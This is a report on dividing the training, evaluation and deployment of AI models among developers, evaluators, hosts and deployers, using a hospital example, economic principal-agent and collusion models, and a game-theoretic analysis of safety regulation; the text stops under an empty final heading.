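# Dividing the building, testing and deployment of AI systems among separate parties

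## The three roles and how to judge their separation

An artificial intelligence (AI) model usually passes through several organisations before it reaches its users. One company trains it, others may test it, and many more build it into products or use it in their own work. The largest AI companies train models, test them in-house and sell them as finished services, but they also bring in outside testers and sell access to businesses, hospitals and public agencies that could not train such a model themselves.

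Outside testing drew more attention in 2026, after AI systems repeatedly acted in ways their developers did not expect. On 29 September President Trump presented a voluntary document in which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Evaluators told NPR that no common standards govern how they work with the companies they assess, so "independent" can describe very different arrangements.

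### Developer, evaluator and deployer

The developer is the organisation that trains a model and decides whether to release it. An evaluator is anyone who tests the model or examines the developer's safety practices. The deployer puts the model into use, in its own product or its own work, whether or not it trained the model. A developer that offers its model to the public as a chat service is also a deployer.

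Suppose a hospital wants an assistant that reads patient records, drafts discharge letters and suggests drug doses for a doctor to approve. The hospital cannot train a model, so it buys access to one, and the work is split among four organisations that each see a different part of the system. An AI company trained the model and hired a contractor to test it before release. A cloud company runs the model on its servers. The hospital's software staff wrote the model's instructions, connected it to the patient records and decided which doctors may use it.

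| Organisation | Role | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Developer | Training data, internal tests, known faults | Patient records; how doctors treat the suggestions |
| Testing contractor | Evaluator | The model version and documents it received | Training data; the hospital's assistant |
| Cloud company | Host | Which version is running, traffic, outages | Whether a suggested dose was right |
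| Hospital | Deployer | Records, errors, complaints, staff habits | How the developer trained the model and which tests it failed |

In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) call the information the developer holds "upstream" and the information that arises in use "downstream". They argue that a thorough evaluation needs both, and that often nobody collects the downstream information.

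The borders between the roles can shift. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, a company also counts as a developer if it significantly extends a leading model's capabilities, for instance by training it further. A hospital that did so would take on part of the developer's role. The paper defines deploying as making a system available for economically relevant use, which could include what the cloud company does. Here the cloud company counts as a host, and the hospital counts as the deployer because it chose the use.

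### Who employs the evaluator, and who pays

First-party evaluators work inside the developer, second-party evaluators work for it under contract, and third-party evaluators are independent of it. These terms are standard in conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product or service meets stated requirements. According to the British standards body BSI, every industry has some form of conformity assessment. In the hospital example, the developer's own safety staff are first-party evaluators and the contractor is a second-party evaluator. A university group that tested the model on its own initiative, with no contract, would be a third-party evaluator.

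The contractor has its own offices, staff and name, but it is not independent of the developer, which chose it, pays it and will decide whether to hire it again. An arrangement in which the organisation under examination chooses and pays its examiner is called auditee-pays. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's, describes how evaluators who depend on the developer for future work may soften their findings.

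This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If the contractor finds a dosing error that might be serious or might be a quirk of the test, it has to decide which to report, and calling it a quirk won't lose it a client. Brundage and colleagues warn that such bias can be unconscious, and that audits risk becoming rubber stamps when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they assess. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless robust safeguards against conflicts of interest are in place. A contract with a fixed fee and a guaranteed right to publish would weaken the incentive to be lenient, though the developer would still have chosen the contractor.

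Sources use these labels differently. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) use "second-party" for contractors, as this report does. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) applies the term to another team in the same organisation or to a customer, which would make the hospital a second party. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired auditor "external" and keeps "third-party" for those whom the audited organisation did not hire, such as regulators and journalists. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call a hired consultant a third party. So when a developer says that "a third party" tested its model, readers can't tell from the label who paid for the test.

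### Testing a model, testing a product, auditing a company

A model test gives questions or tasks to the model itself. The contractor might describe two thousand invented patients, ask for the right dose of a blood thinner for each, and count the mistakes. A product test covers the assistant as doctors use it, with the hospital's instructions, record system and screens. The assistant can fail even when the model does well on its own. For example, the record system might send a patient's weight in pounds and the model might read it as kilograms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) makes the more general point that the capabilities of such systems depend on context, prompting, connected tools and interactions with other systems downstream.

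Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which gives assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. An auditor of the developer would want to know whether anyone inside had reported dosing errors, who had the power to delay the release, and how well the company guards the model against theft, none of which can be learned by giving the model test questions.

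Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole system or organisation from one part of it. A hospital makes this error if it treats the contractor's good score as clearance for its own assistant. They also argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if someone has audited the underlying model too. Kalkar and colleagues would limit every finding to the version, setting and use that the evaluator examined, and require a new review when the developer updates the model.

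Providers that host a model may switch to a compressed or weaker version without notice when their servers are overloaded, which Brundage and colleagues list among the practical obstacles for evaluators. The model the hospital's doctors use on a busy morning may then differ from the one the contractor tested, and neither the contractor nor the hospital would know.

### Degrees of separation

The mildest form of separation is a separate team in the same firm. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) describes an internal audit team that checks the work of the company's risk managers and gives the board its own account of how well they handle risk. Such a team can see documents that no outsider sees. But its members share an employer with the people they check, and according to *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025), outside stakeholders and the public do not regard internal audits as credible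 and independent.

A paid contractor's testers work for a separate employer, but the developer still pays for their work. A non-profit that finds its own funding doesn't depend on the developer's fees, though it may have other ties to the developer. METR, a prominent non-profit evaluator, takes no payment from AI companies for its work, but according to NPR it has disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free use of the companies' products give it a reason to keep relations cordial. A government institute such as the UK AI Security Institute has no fees or clients to lose, but it has also needed developers' cooperation. Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, describe developers' participation in outside evaluation as voluntary. They also doubt that most governments can recruit enough specialists or keep pace with the technology, and they would rather not concentrate oversight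 in one institution.

One party can depend on another for more than money. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) distinguish design authority, the power to decide what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, funding and model access that a test requires. They treat a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control for as long as it runs, but credits from a technology provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, because the provider can withdraw them. By this measure, a non-profit that tested the hospital's model on free credits from the cloud company would take no money from the developer but would still depend on the host.

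Adan and colleagues applied the distinction to twelve African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and found that those with design authority but not infrastructure authority were at most partially independent. This follows in part from their definitions, which require an independent evaluator to be able to run and repeat tests, but it does show how common it is to have only design authority. Government bodies can also lack infrastructure authority. In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, Kenya's AI safety institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it ran any of the models itself.

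### Oversight cost and hidden risk

Two quantities are useful for comparing these arrangements. The first, oversight cost, is everything the parties spend on finding and correcting unsafe behaviour, including testers' fees, lawyers' time on the contract, security measures for outside access and the cost of a delayed release. Brundage and colleagues expect an audit to cost more when people need more confidence in its results, since auditors who take less on trust have more to check.

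A hidden risk is one that some party could have found or disclosed, but that neither the people making decisions nor the people exposed to it learn about. The confusion of pounds and kilograms is a hidden risk, because the hospital's software staff could have caught it in an afternoon. So is a dosing error that the developer's staff noticed during training but left out of the documents they sent to customers. A fault that no available method could detect also endangers patients, but no division of labour among the parties would have revealed it.

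An arrangement can lower oversight cost and raise hidden risk at the same time. Suppose forty hospitals buy the same model and each would spend $50,000 testing it, or $2 million in all. Sharing one $300,000 test instead would save them $1.7 million, and that test may well be better than anything a single hospital could manage. But if the hospitals also stop testing their own assistants, each keeps whatever faults its own record system introduces. The reverse happens when a developer opens its records to two outside teams and delays a release for a month while they work. The developer spends more, but less risk stays hidden. A low testing bill alone is therefore weak evidence that an arrangement is efficient.

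### The case for dividing the work, and the case against

Those who favour separation hold that specialists test better and more cheaply, and have less reason to excuse the faults they find. A company that trains a model also wants to sell it, and Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. An outside evaluator brings a fresh view, and one that works with several developers can apply lessons from one to the next. Bommasani and colleagues argue that thousands of people are willing to probe AI models, far more than any company employs, and that their diversity helps them notice problems a uniform staff would miss. Outside researchers can also respond quickly when a new problem appears, according to *FLARE-AI* (2026). The argument about cost is the same as for the forty hospitals. Brundage and colleagues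 expect credible shared audits to spare enterprises and public agencies from having to evaluate leading models on their own, which would help most where in-house expertise is limited.

Much of this applies fully only to third parties. A contractor paid by the developer may have all of the specialist's skill but little of the independence.

The argument against separation is that it leaves each party knowing less. Brundage and colleagues report that outside assessors generally work with a fraction of the developer's computing budget, staff and tools, and rarely have more than a few weeks. Kalkar and colleagues point out that deployers, too, rarely have the developer information they would need to test their own products. They cite the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, which relied on an outside firm, FAST Enterprises, for data requests about its own algorithmic system. When the state's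 auditor general asked for data, the agency failed to provide it in a credible, complete and timely form, which impeded later audits. A single organisation that trained, tested and ran its own system would at least hold all the records, though it might choose not to examine them.

Another risk is that each party assumes another has checked. Suppose the contractor and the hospital each miss a given fault one time in five, and their misses are unrelated. Both then miss it one time in twenty-five. If each relaxes because the other is also looking, and now misses the fault half the time, both miss it one time in four, which is worse than a single careful checker. These figures are invented, and whether organisations relax in this way is an empirical question. Brundage and colleagues welcome a shared audit in place of each deployer's own evaluation. That substitution is harmless if the hospital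 redirects its effort to its own assistant, but dangerous if the hospital, whatever its legal duties as a deployer, treats the audit as sufficient.

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) identify companies' conflicts of interest and the information and skill that good tests require as key challenges. They propose nine criteria for choosing among four arrangements, which range from government-led development of tests to development by the AI company itself. On this view, the right degree of separation may differ between kinds of test.

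### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Medicine often gives priority to randomised trials. Bommasani and colleagues think the science of AI evaluation is too immature for randomised trials to take priority, so they also accept historical cases, modelling and simulation as evidence. Each has limits. Economic theory can show that a conclusion follows from assumptions, for example about what a buyer can observe, but cannot show that those assumptions hold for AI companies. Simulations of AI markets can follow many developers and testers at once, but their results depend on the behaviour the modeller wrote in.

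Field studies of paid inspectors in other industries measure what people did when money was at stake, and the randomised ones can isolate the effect of who pays. Applying them to AI requires an analogy, since the methods for checking a factory's emissions are more settled than those for checking a language model. Contracts and laws show what the parties may do and who can stop whom, but not how often anyone uses those powers.

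Published results of outside assessments can prove that an outsider found a fault, but not that the developer would have missed it, unless we also know what its own staff had already seen. Unpublished findings are also missing from this evidence. Incident reports trace a single failure closely, often with internal records, but they cover only failures that became known and don't count similar arrangements that worked. Studies of the handover from developer to deployer can document which information was lost. It is harder to tell whether dividing the roles caused the loss without a comparable company that both trained and deployed its own model.

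## Economic theory of giving building and testing to different parties

Economists have long studied when one party should do two jobs and when two parties should divide them. They developed most of the models below with schools, sales forces, public works and research laboratories in mind, so each model needs some adaptation before it applies to AI testing.

### Shared fixed costs

The simplest argument for an outside evaluator is that several developers can share the cost of one set of tests. Suppose that a test suite costs F to build and that n developers each need one. If every developer builds its own, they spend nF in total. If a single evaluator builds one suite and runs it for all of them, the total is F + na, where a is the added cost of each engagement, including the contract, secure access to the model and any delay to the release. Sharing is cheaper when a is less than F(n−1)/n.

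Suppose, with invented figures, that a test suite costs $8 million and five developers each need one. Five separate suites would cost $40 million, so sharing one saves money as long as each engagement adds less than $6.4 million. The shared arrangement costs $18 million if each engagement adds $2 million, but $43 million if each adds $7 million, which is more than the five separate suites. A few weeks' delay to a profitable product could easily cost a developer $7 million. With two developers, the limit falls to $4 million per engagement.

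The calculation assumes that one suite works for every company. If $3 million of the $8 million pays for work that the evaluator must repeat for each model, only $5 million can be shared and the limit drops from $6.4 million to $4 million. The calculation also assumes that the shared suite is as good as the five it replaces, but a gap in it would leave the same fault undetected at all five companies.

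The five developers could pay jointly for a test suite and each run it in-house, so sharing tests doesn't require giving an outsider access. Fixed costs are a reason to share tests, but the case for a separate tester has to rest on other grounds, mainly incentives.

### Two tasks, one of them hard to measure

Economists usually analyse incentives with a principal, who wants work done, and an agent, who does it (here a person or firm, not an AI system). The principal cannot see how hard the agent works and has to pay according to an imperfect measure of the result. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled an agent with several tasks that compete for the same time and attention. Their opening example is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. The teacher spends more time on the basic skills the test measures and less on curiosity, creative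 thinking and writing, which it does not measure.

A team that both builds and tests an AI model could be in the teacher's position. Its managers can see whether the model launched on time and how it scored on benchmarks. They can't easily see how hard the team looked for faults, because a short list of faults may mean either that the model is sound or that the team didn't look hard. A launch bonus then draws the team's effort away from looking for faults.

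In the linear version of the model, the agent puts effort t₁ into building and t₂ into searching. The principal observes only x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ², and pays β + αx, a fixed salary plus a bonus at rate α. Agents dislike uncertain income, to a degree r, so a noisy bonus has a cost of ½rα²σ². The best contract maximises the value of the work, minus the agent's cost of effort, minus this cost of risk. The salary β drops out because it only moves money from one party to the other. If the agent does at least some searching without a bonus for it, the best bonus rate for building is

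α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ is the value to the principal of a little more building, and B₂ is the value of a little more searching. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task becomes more tiring as the agent does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring one task becomes as the agent does more of the other.

For example, suppose B₁ is 10, and C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² are all 1. If the tasks don't compete (C₁₂ = 0), the best bonus rate is 5. If they do compete (C₁₂ = 0.5) and extra searching is worth 12, the rate falls to about 2.3. If extra searching is worth 20 instead, the rate is zero, although building is as valuable and as easy to measure as before. Measuring building better wouldn't raise the rate, because the formula's numerator is zero whatever the value of σ².

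Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a result for an extreme case, in which the agent can shift effort freely between the tasks and the product is worthless without work on the unmeasured one. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the agent to put no effort into the other, so a flat salary is best even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. The proof assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

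The principal can also avoid the problem by splitting the job. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. They find that only one worker should be responsible for each task, since two people whose pay depends on the same noisy measure both bear its risk. One worker should take all the tasks that are hard to measure, with weaker bonuses and less total work, and the other should take those that are easy to measure, with stronger bonuses. A company can then reward its builders for launching on time without tempting its testers to stop looking for flaws.

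In *Job Design and Incentives*, Balmaceda (2011) contrasts this way of grouping tasks with the approach of Dewatripont and Tirole, who would put conflicting tasks in separate jobs. Both approaches support separating building from testing, because faults are harder to count than launches and a tester's success is a setback for the builder.

#### A separate job or a separate company

None of this requires the tester to work for another company. Holmstrom and Milgrom also compare employees with independent contractors, who own the assets they work with and keep any gain in the assets' value. Contractors need strong bonuses for current output, or they will spend too much effort on their own assets. Strong bonuses are expensive when performance is noisy, so a salaried employee is then the better choice. They cite research on electronics firms, which tended to use their own sales staff instead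 of outside representatives where individual sales were hard to measure.

A developer that reasoned only in this way would test its models with salaried staff. The argument for an outsider depends on a conflict of interest that Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory leaves out. Their principal receives the full benefit of the work and so wants it done well, but a fault in an AI model may mostly hurt users and bystanders, and the developer may prefer not to hear of it, or at least not to see it published. If the principal is the public, the closest match to their result is a salaried inspector employed by the public, rather than a contractor who depends on the developer for the next job.

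In their analysis of side work, an employer can strengthen the incentive for one task by rewarding it or by removing whatever competes with it, and should rely more on removal when performance is hard to measure. That would support banning evaluators from selling consulting services to the developers they test.

#### Where the multitask argument weakens

Olsen and Torsvik (1994) state the rule conditionally in *Limited Intertemporal Commitment and Job Design*. If tasks are substitutes for the worker, the employer should separate them or, where that is impossible, group those that are equally easy to evaluate. Building and testing may not be pure substitutes. Someone who trained a model may have a good idea of where it is likely to fail, which makes testing it easier for them than for a stranger. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that their job-design model excludes such complementary tasks.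 They also concede that it exaggerates how freely an employer can separate tasks, since output and quality often come from the same hour of work. For example, an engineer who checks training data while preparing it is building and testing at the same time.

The case for separating jobs also depends on being able to measure them separately. *Optimal Task Assignments* (Balmaceda, 2014) studies risk-neutral agents whose pay depends on a single measure of their combined result. The principal can get any mix of efforts by hiring specialists. One person doing every task can be induced to supply only some of those mixes, but at a lower cost, and the principal usually prefers one person. A developer whose only real evidence is whether the finished product caused trouble would be close to this case, since it couldn't tell whether a tester was good or just lucky.

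Holmstrom and Milgrom's finding against shared responsibility is not a reason to avoid double-checking, because in their model a second worker on a task adds only effort that the first could have supplied. A second tester may also notice a fault that the first would have missed however long they looked.

### Projects in two stages

Developers usually do much of the building before the testing, and the order can matter. *Allocating control in agency problems with limited liability and sequential hidden actions* (Schmitz, 2005) analyses a project with two stages, such as research followed by product development. The principal cares only about the final product, which is worth V. First-stage effort costs c₁ and succeeds with probability p. Second-stage effort costs c₂ and produces the final product with probability r₁ if the first stage succeeded, or r₀ if it failed. Without second-stage effort,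 the probability is q, which is lower than both. Nobody can observe effort, but everyone can verify whether each stage succeeded. The agents are identical, don't mind risk and have no savings, so the principal can reward but not fine them.

To make effort worthwhile in the second stage, the principal must offer a bonus of c₂/(r − q) for success, where r is r₁ or r₀. Because success sometimes comes without effort, an agent who works hard earns more on average than the effort costs. This surplus, called a rent, is qc₂/(r − q). It is larger after a bad first stage, because effort then makes less difference. An agent who controls both stages therefore has a reason to let the first one fail, and the principal has to pay extra to prevent it. Using a separate agent for each stage avoids this problem, because the first agent gains nothing from the second's larger rent.

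Separation wins when

V ≥ [c₁/(1 − p) + r₀c₂/(r₀ − q)] / (r₀ − q),

and integration wins when V is lower. In a low-value project the principal doesn't bother to pay for second-stage effort after a bad start. One agent can then do both jobs for a single bonus, payable only if both stages succeed, and the hope of earning it is enough to motivate the first stage as well.

In an invented example, first-stage effort costs $100,000 and succeeds half the time. Second-stage effort costs $1 million and raises the chance of a product from 20% to 80% if the first stage succeeded, but only to 40% if it failed. The second-stage rent is about $333,000 after a first-stage success and $1 million after a failure. Separation is better if the product is worth at least $11 million.

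Schmitz then changes the assumptions one at a time. In the same example, if the principal can wait to hire a second agent until the first stage has failed, doing so beats integration when the product is worth $10 million or more. If the second agent can bribe the first to fail, and half of any bribe reaches the first agent, the threshold for separation rises to about $12.7 million. Experience matters most, because integration wins at any product value if a newcomer's second-stage costs are at least 20% higher than those of an agent who already knows the project and the principal must choose between integration and separation at the outset.

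The closest parallel in AI is a team that builds a model and then earns more for repairing it. Such a team might leave faults in place, and giving the repairs to a separate team would remove the temptation. Schmitz's result applies less well to judging whether a model is safe, because he assumes that all parties can verify success. In a safety evaluation, the evidence of success is the evaluator's report, which is itself open to dispute.

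#### Effects of one stage on the cost of the next

Martimort and Pouyet, in *Build It or Not*, reach a different condition for public works such as water systems and prisons. A government pays for a building and then for its operation, and can give both jobs to one firm or divide them. The builder's effort e₁ raises the quality of the building, and the operator's effort e₂ lowers running costs. The builder's effort also reduces running costs by δe₁, where δ (delta) can be positive or negative. It is positive if, for example, a sensible layout makes a prison cheaper to run, and negative if a sophisticated layout needs new procedures that make the prison more expensive to run.

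Martimort and Pouyet assume that both firms dislike risk, that pay is a linear function of results, and that the government can observe quality and running costs but not effort. In their basic model, the builder's pay depends only on quality and the operator's only on costs. One firm should do both jobs if δ is positive, and two firms should divide them if it is negative.

The reason is that a single firm responds to both rewards when it builds. If the government pays at rate a for quality and at rate α for lower running costs, a separate builder supplies effort a, while a combined firm supplies a + αδ. If a is 0.5 and α is 0.4, the combined firm's building effort is 0.7 when δ is 0.5. When δ is −0.5, its effort is only 0.3, because the firm holds back on quality to keep its own running costs down.

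The government could also keep two firms and cut the builder's pay when running costs are high. Martimort and Pouyet find that this helps, but that a combined firm is still better for small positive values of δ. A consortium whose members share risk can be better than separate firms even when δ is slightly negative. Separation can be better despite a positive δ when nobody can verify quality, the builder's only incentive is owning the building, and ownership already leads it to invest too much in quality. Martimort and Pouyet warn that bundling can leave more profit with a firm that has private information, which gives the firm a reason to influence the official who chooses between the arrangements.

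Operating a building resembles deploying a model more than testing one, and researchers have modelled the relation between developers and deployers directly. For testing, the question is whether better building makes testing cheaper. Careful records of the training data probably reduce the cost of testing, which favours integration. Added capabilities probably don't, since they give testers more to examine. The sign of δ therefore depends on what the developer improves. An outside evaluator could recover part of the benefit of integration by charging by the hour, so that a developer would pay more to have a badly documented model tested. But Martimort and Pouyet assume that everyone can see running costs, so the operator in their model has no opportunity to give a flattering account of the building. Their model therefore doesn't account for an evaluator's opportunity to give a flattering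 account of an AI system.

#### Partial integration

Two tasks can also be partly integrated. Khalil, Kim and Shin (2006), in *Optimal Task Design*, study planning that produces useful information but whose outcome the principal can't observe. Letting the planner also carry out the project may encourage planning, but they find that partial integration encourages it best, because the value of information doesn't rise steadily as the two tasks are brought closer together. The planner can be more diligent when a second agent might take over the project. A drawback is that the principal changes the size of the project to make information more valuable, sometimes to the point of investing too much.

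In AI terms, a developer might assess the risks of its own model while knowing that an outside team could take over later testing. Full separation would do worse in the economic model because a planner with no part in the project has less use for the information. The result depends on planning being unobservable, and it concerns the effort to collect information, not a developer's willingness to publish what it has learned.

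### What the producer does with its own test results

Separation is expensive when each party knows something that the others don't. *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* (Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort, 2025) describes a model by Gilbert and Riordan in which a regulator needs two complementary goods and doesn't know what either costs to make. A supplier with private knowledge of its costs can keep some extra profit. Two separate suppliers can each do this, so one combined firm tends to be cheaper unless separation brings strong competition to at least one of the stages. In another model in the review, by McAfee and McMillan, losses from private information accumulate as information passes through more layers of a hierarchy.

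Testing fits the first condition because a test and the model being tested are complementary. Competition among evaluators might offset the added cost, but only if they compete on the quality of their tests rather than on leniency.

A combined firm does better only if it passes on what it knows. Jeon's *Relying on the agent in charge of production for project evaluation* studies a principal who must choose between a safe project with a fixed revenue and a risky one. The producer has private information about its costs and also receives a signal about whether the risky project will be profitable. If a signal in favour of the risky project is also good news for the producer, the principal can leave evaluation to the producer and get the same outcome as if she had received the signal herself. If such a signal is bad news for the producer, the principal may have to bias her choice towards one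 project or the other to allow for the producer's conflicting incentives.

For AI, the risky project is releasing a model. Developers gain from reporting tests that find no serious fault, so an outsider adds little by reporting them too, though someone may still need to confirm the results. Developers also gain from withholding results that reveal a serious fault. This fits Jeon's model only loosely, because bad news in his model favours the risky project, while a serious fault counts against release. His distinction still suggests that independence is most useful in tests whose results could stop a release.

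The producer may also influence how hard the test is. In *Disincentive Effects of Evaluation*, Boleslavsky, Carlin and Cotton (2019) model donors who choose which projects to fund from those designed by researchers and charities. Once a project has been designed, the donors would want a more rigorous evaluation than the designers prefer. A developer with the same preference as the designers can choose an easier test without hiding any result.

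### Collusion between examiner and examined

A separate examiner helps only if the examined party can't win it over. In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that was the basis for a 1986 article, Tirole (1985) analysed organisations in which a principal relies on a supervisor for information about an agent. His central point is that coalitions within such a hierarchy can greatly reduce supervisory effort and communication between levels.

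Suppose an evaluator finds a fault that would delay a release and cost the developer $10 million. The developer would gain by paying the evaluator any smaller sum to stay silent. Secret deals are inefficient, however, and Schmitz assumes, following Tirole's later work, that only part of a side payment reaches the recipient. If 30% gets through, the evaluator receives at most $3 million, and a principal can keep it honest by making a truthful report worth at least $3 million more to it than silence without a bribe. The principal could pay a reward for reporting faults or rely on the evaluator's fear for its reputation. But if only one suppressed fault in five comes to light, the damage to the evaluator's reputation would have to be $15 million to have the same effect.

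Nobody need pay a bribe, or even mention one, if the evaluator hopes for next year's contract.

Rewarding an evaluator for reporting faults also has drawbacks. The evaluator may exaggerate faults to earn more, and its income depends partly on luck. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes the supervisor in Tirole's model as averse to risk, so whoever designs the contract must weigh preventing collusion against the supervisor's need for a steady income.

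An examiner can agree to misport a finding, or agree beforehand to stop monitoring. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) finds that the principal can ignore the second kind of collusion if monitoring is likely to produce information at low cost. This result may not apply to deep tests of AI models, which can be expensive and often find nothing. If an evaluator skips a difficult test, there is also no suppressed finding for anyone to uncover later.

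In Tirole's hierarchy, a principal who wants the truth employs the supervisor and can outbid the agent. When the developer pays its own examiner, nobody can outbid the developer. Vafaï's *La collusion dans les firmes* extends the standard model to collusion between the principal and the supervisor, and notes that a firm may choose to deter one kind of collusion while allowing the other. A regulator, an insurer or a group of customers could take the principal's place, but would have to choose and pay the examiner. Field studies in other industries have measured the effect of that change.

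### Finding faults and disclosing them

The models so far treat a party's ability to find faults separately from its willingness to report them. A tester is useful to the public only if it both finds faults and reports them. In the invented example below, the share of all faults that a tester discloses is the share it finds multiplied by the share of those that it makes public.

| Tester | Finds | Discloses, of what it finds | Discloses, of all faults |
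|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 80% | 60% | 48% |
| Outsider | 50% | 95% | 47.5% |
| Outsider with better access | 75% | 95% | about 71% |

With poor access, the outsider finds fewer faults than the insider but discloses nearly the same number, because it is more honest about what it finds. With better access, the outsider discloses far more, and the insider would have to disclose 89% of its findings to match it. If the insider and an outsider with poor access both search and report independently, together they disclose about 73% of the faults. If the outsider finds only faults that the insider also finds, together they disclose 67%. This is still 19 percentage points more than the insider discloses alone, because the outsider reports faults that the insider withholds.

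Several assumptions behind these figures are doubtful for AI. The percentages assume a known total number of faults, but nobody knows how many a large model has. A developer could plant some faults and count how many each tester finds, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. The total also changes whenever the developer updates the model.

The example treats all faults as equally serious. Suppose instead that ten faults in a hundred are severe and the insider finds eight of them. It could disclose one of the eight, along with 47 minor faults, and still reach its 48%. The outsider with poor access would find five of the severe faults and disclose nearly all of them. Two testers that disclose almost the same share of faults can therefore leave very different risks hidden.

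The example understates how much an insider can improve safety because it counts only the faults disclosed. Of every hundred faults, the insider finds but doesn't disclose 32, and its colleagues may repair some of these before release. If they repair half, 64% of all faults are either disclosed or repaired. An outsider without access to the developer's engineers can't arrange such repairs, but users and regulators can't confirm repairs that aren't disclosed.

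The most questionable assumption is that access and disclosure are independent. The developer controls access, and it may grant more only in exchange for a redaction right, a contractual right to remove information from the evaluator's published report. If such a right cut the share of discovered faults that the outside evaluator discloses from 95% to 60%, the evaluator would disclose 45% of all faults with better access, slightly fewer than with poor access. With these figures, better access leaves the public better informed only if the evaluator can publish more than about 63% of what it finds.

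## Models and simulations of AI markets with divided safety work

A developer and a deployer can both make a product safer, and each gains when the other does the work. In the hospital example, the AI company could train its model to ask for a patient's missing weight before suggesting a dose, or the hospital's software staff could add a check. Either one can save money by doing less if it expects the other to deal with the problem, which economists call free-riding. Unlike the multitask model, in which one agent divides effort between tasks, free-riding involves two companies with separate budgets.

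### A developer and a deployer that share revenue

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) analyses a game between a company that produces a general-purpose model (the developer) and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use (the deployer). The order of moves comes from *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023), which studied investment in performance but included no safety rules.

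A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to split the revenue, the developer invests in safety, and the deployer adds to it. Either company can pull out, and then neither earns anything. In the simplest version, safety is a single number and revenue rises in proportion to it. Each company's cost rises with the square of the improvement it makes. The deployer can't reduce the level of safety the developer reached.

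Let x be the level of safety that the developer reaches and y the level of the finished product. If the companies share revenue equally and all the constants are 1, their profits are:

- developer: y/2 − x²
- deployer: y/2 − (y − x)²

Without regulation, the deployer adds 0.25 to whatever safety level the product already has, because any further improvement would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The developer also adds 0.25, for the same reason. The product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns 0.1875.

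Now suppose the regulator requires the deployer, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.4. The product is already at 0.5, but the duty changes what happens if the developer invests nothing. Without the duty, the deployer would stop at 0.25 and the developer would lose revenue. With the duty, the deployer has to reach 0.4 or give up the product, and it chooses to reach 0.4 because its revenue of 0.2 still exceeds its cost of 0.16. The developer also receives 0.2, at no cost, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4. The deployer's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04.

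When the companies split revenue equally, a duty below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by continuing to invest. A duty between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety to the level of the duty. A duty above 0.5 raises safety, up to a level of 2. Above that, costs exceed revenue however the companies divide it, so they abandon the product.

Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some duty on the deployer alone will backfire whenever both companies receive a share of the revenue. A duty backfires only if it is lower than the level of safety the companies would reach without it and the developer earns more when the deployer merely complies. The range of harmful duties is wider when the developer has a larger share, because a developer with a small share invests little and so has little to withdraw. Duties between 0.45 and 0.5 backfire if the developer keeps 20%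 of the revenue, and the range starts at about 0.30 if it keeps 80%.

The proof shows that safety falls, but the fall may be small. The calculations above hold the split fixed, whereas in the researchers' example the companies choose the split that maximises their joint profit. With a deployer's duty of 0.49, the developer's share rises from 50% to about 88%, and the developer invests 0.245 instead of 0.25. Safety drops by 2%, from 0.5 to 0.49, and the deployer's profit falls to zero.

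A duty on both companies can work better. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25, more than without regulation. Each pays the full cost of its own improvements but receives only half the revenue they bring in, so both would gain if they each invested more. A promise to do so isn't credible without enforcement, because the deployer would earn more by breaking it once the developer had invested. The regulation makes the promise binding, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

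In this example, safety depends mostly on the deployer's duty. At an equal split, a duty of 1 on the deployer alone would also bring safety to 1. The developer would then invest only about 0.29, just enough to keep the deployer in the market, and would earn 0.41 while the deployer earned nothing. So the developer's duty mainly determines who pays for the safety.

Laufer and colleagues also solved 49,686 versions of a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Regulation again backfired when it required slightly less safety than there would have been without it and the duty fell mainly on the deployer. In a separate example with one developer and three deployers, a duty on the deployers alone made two of the three products less safe than they would have been without regulation.

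### One provider and several competing deployers

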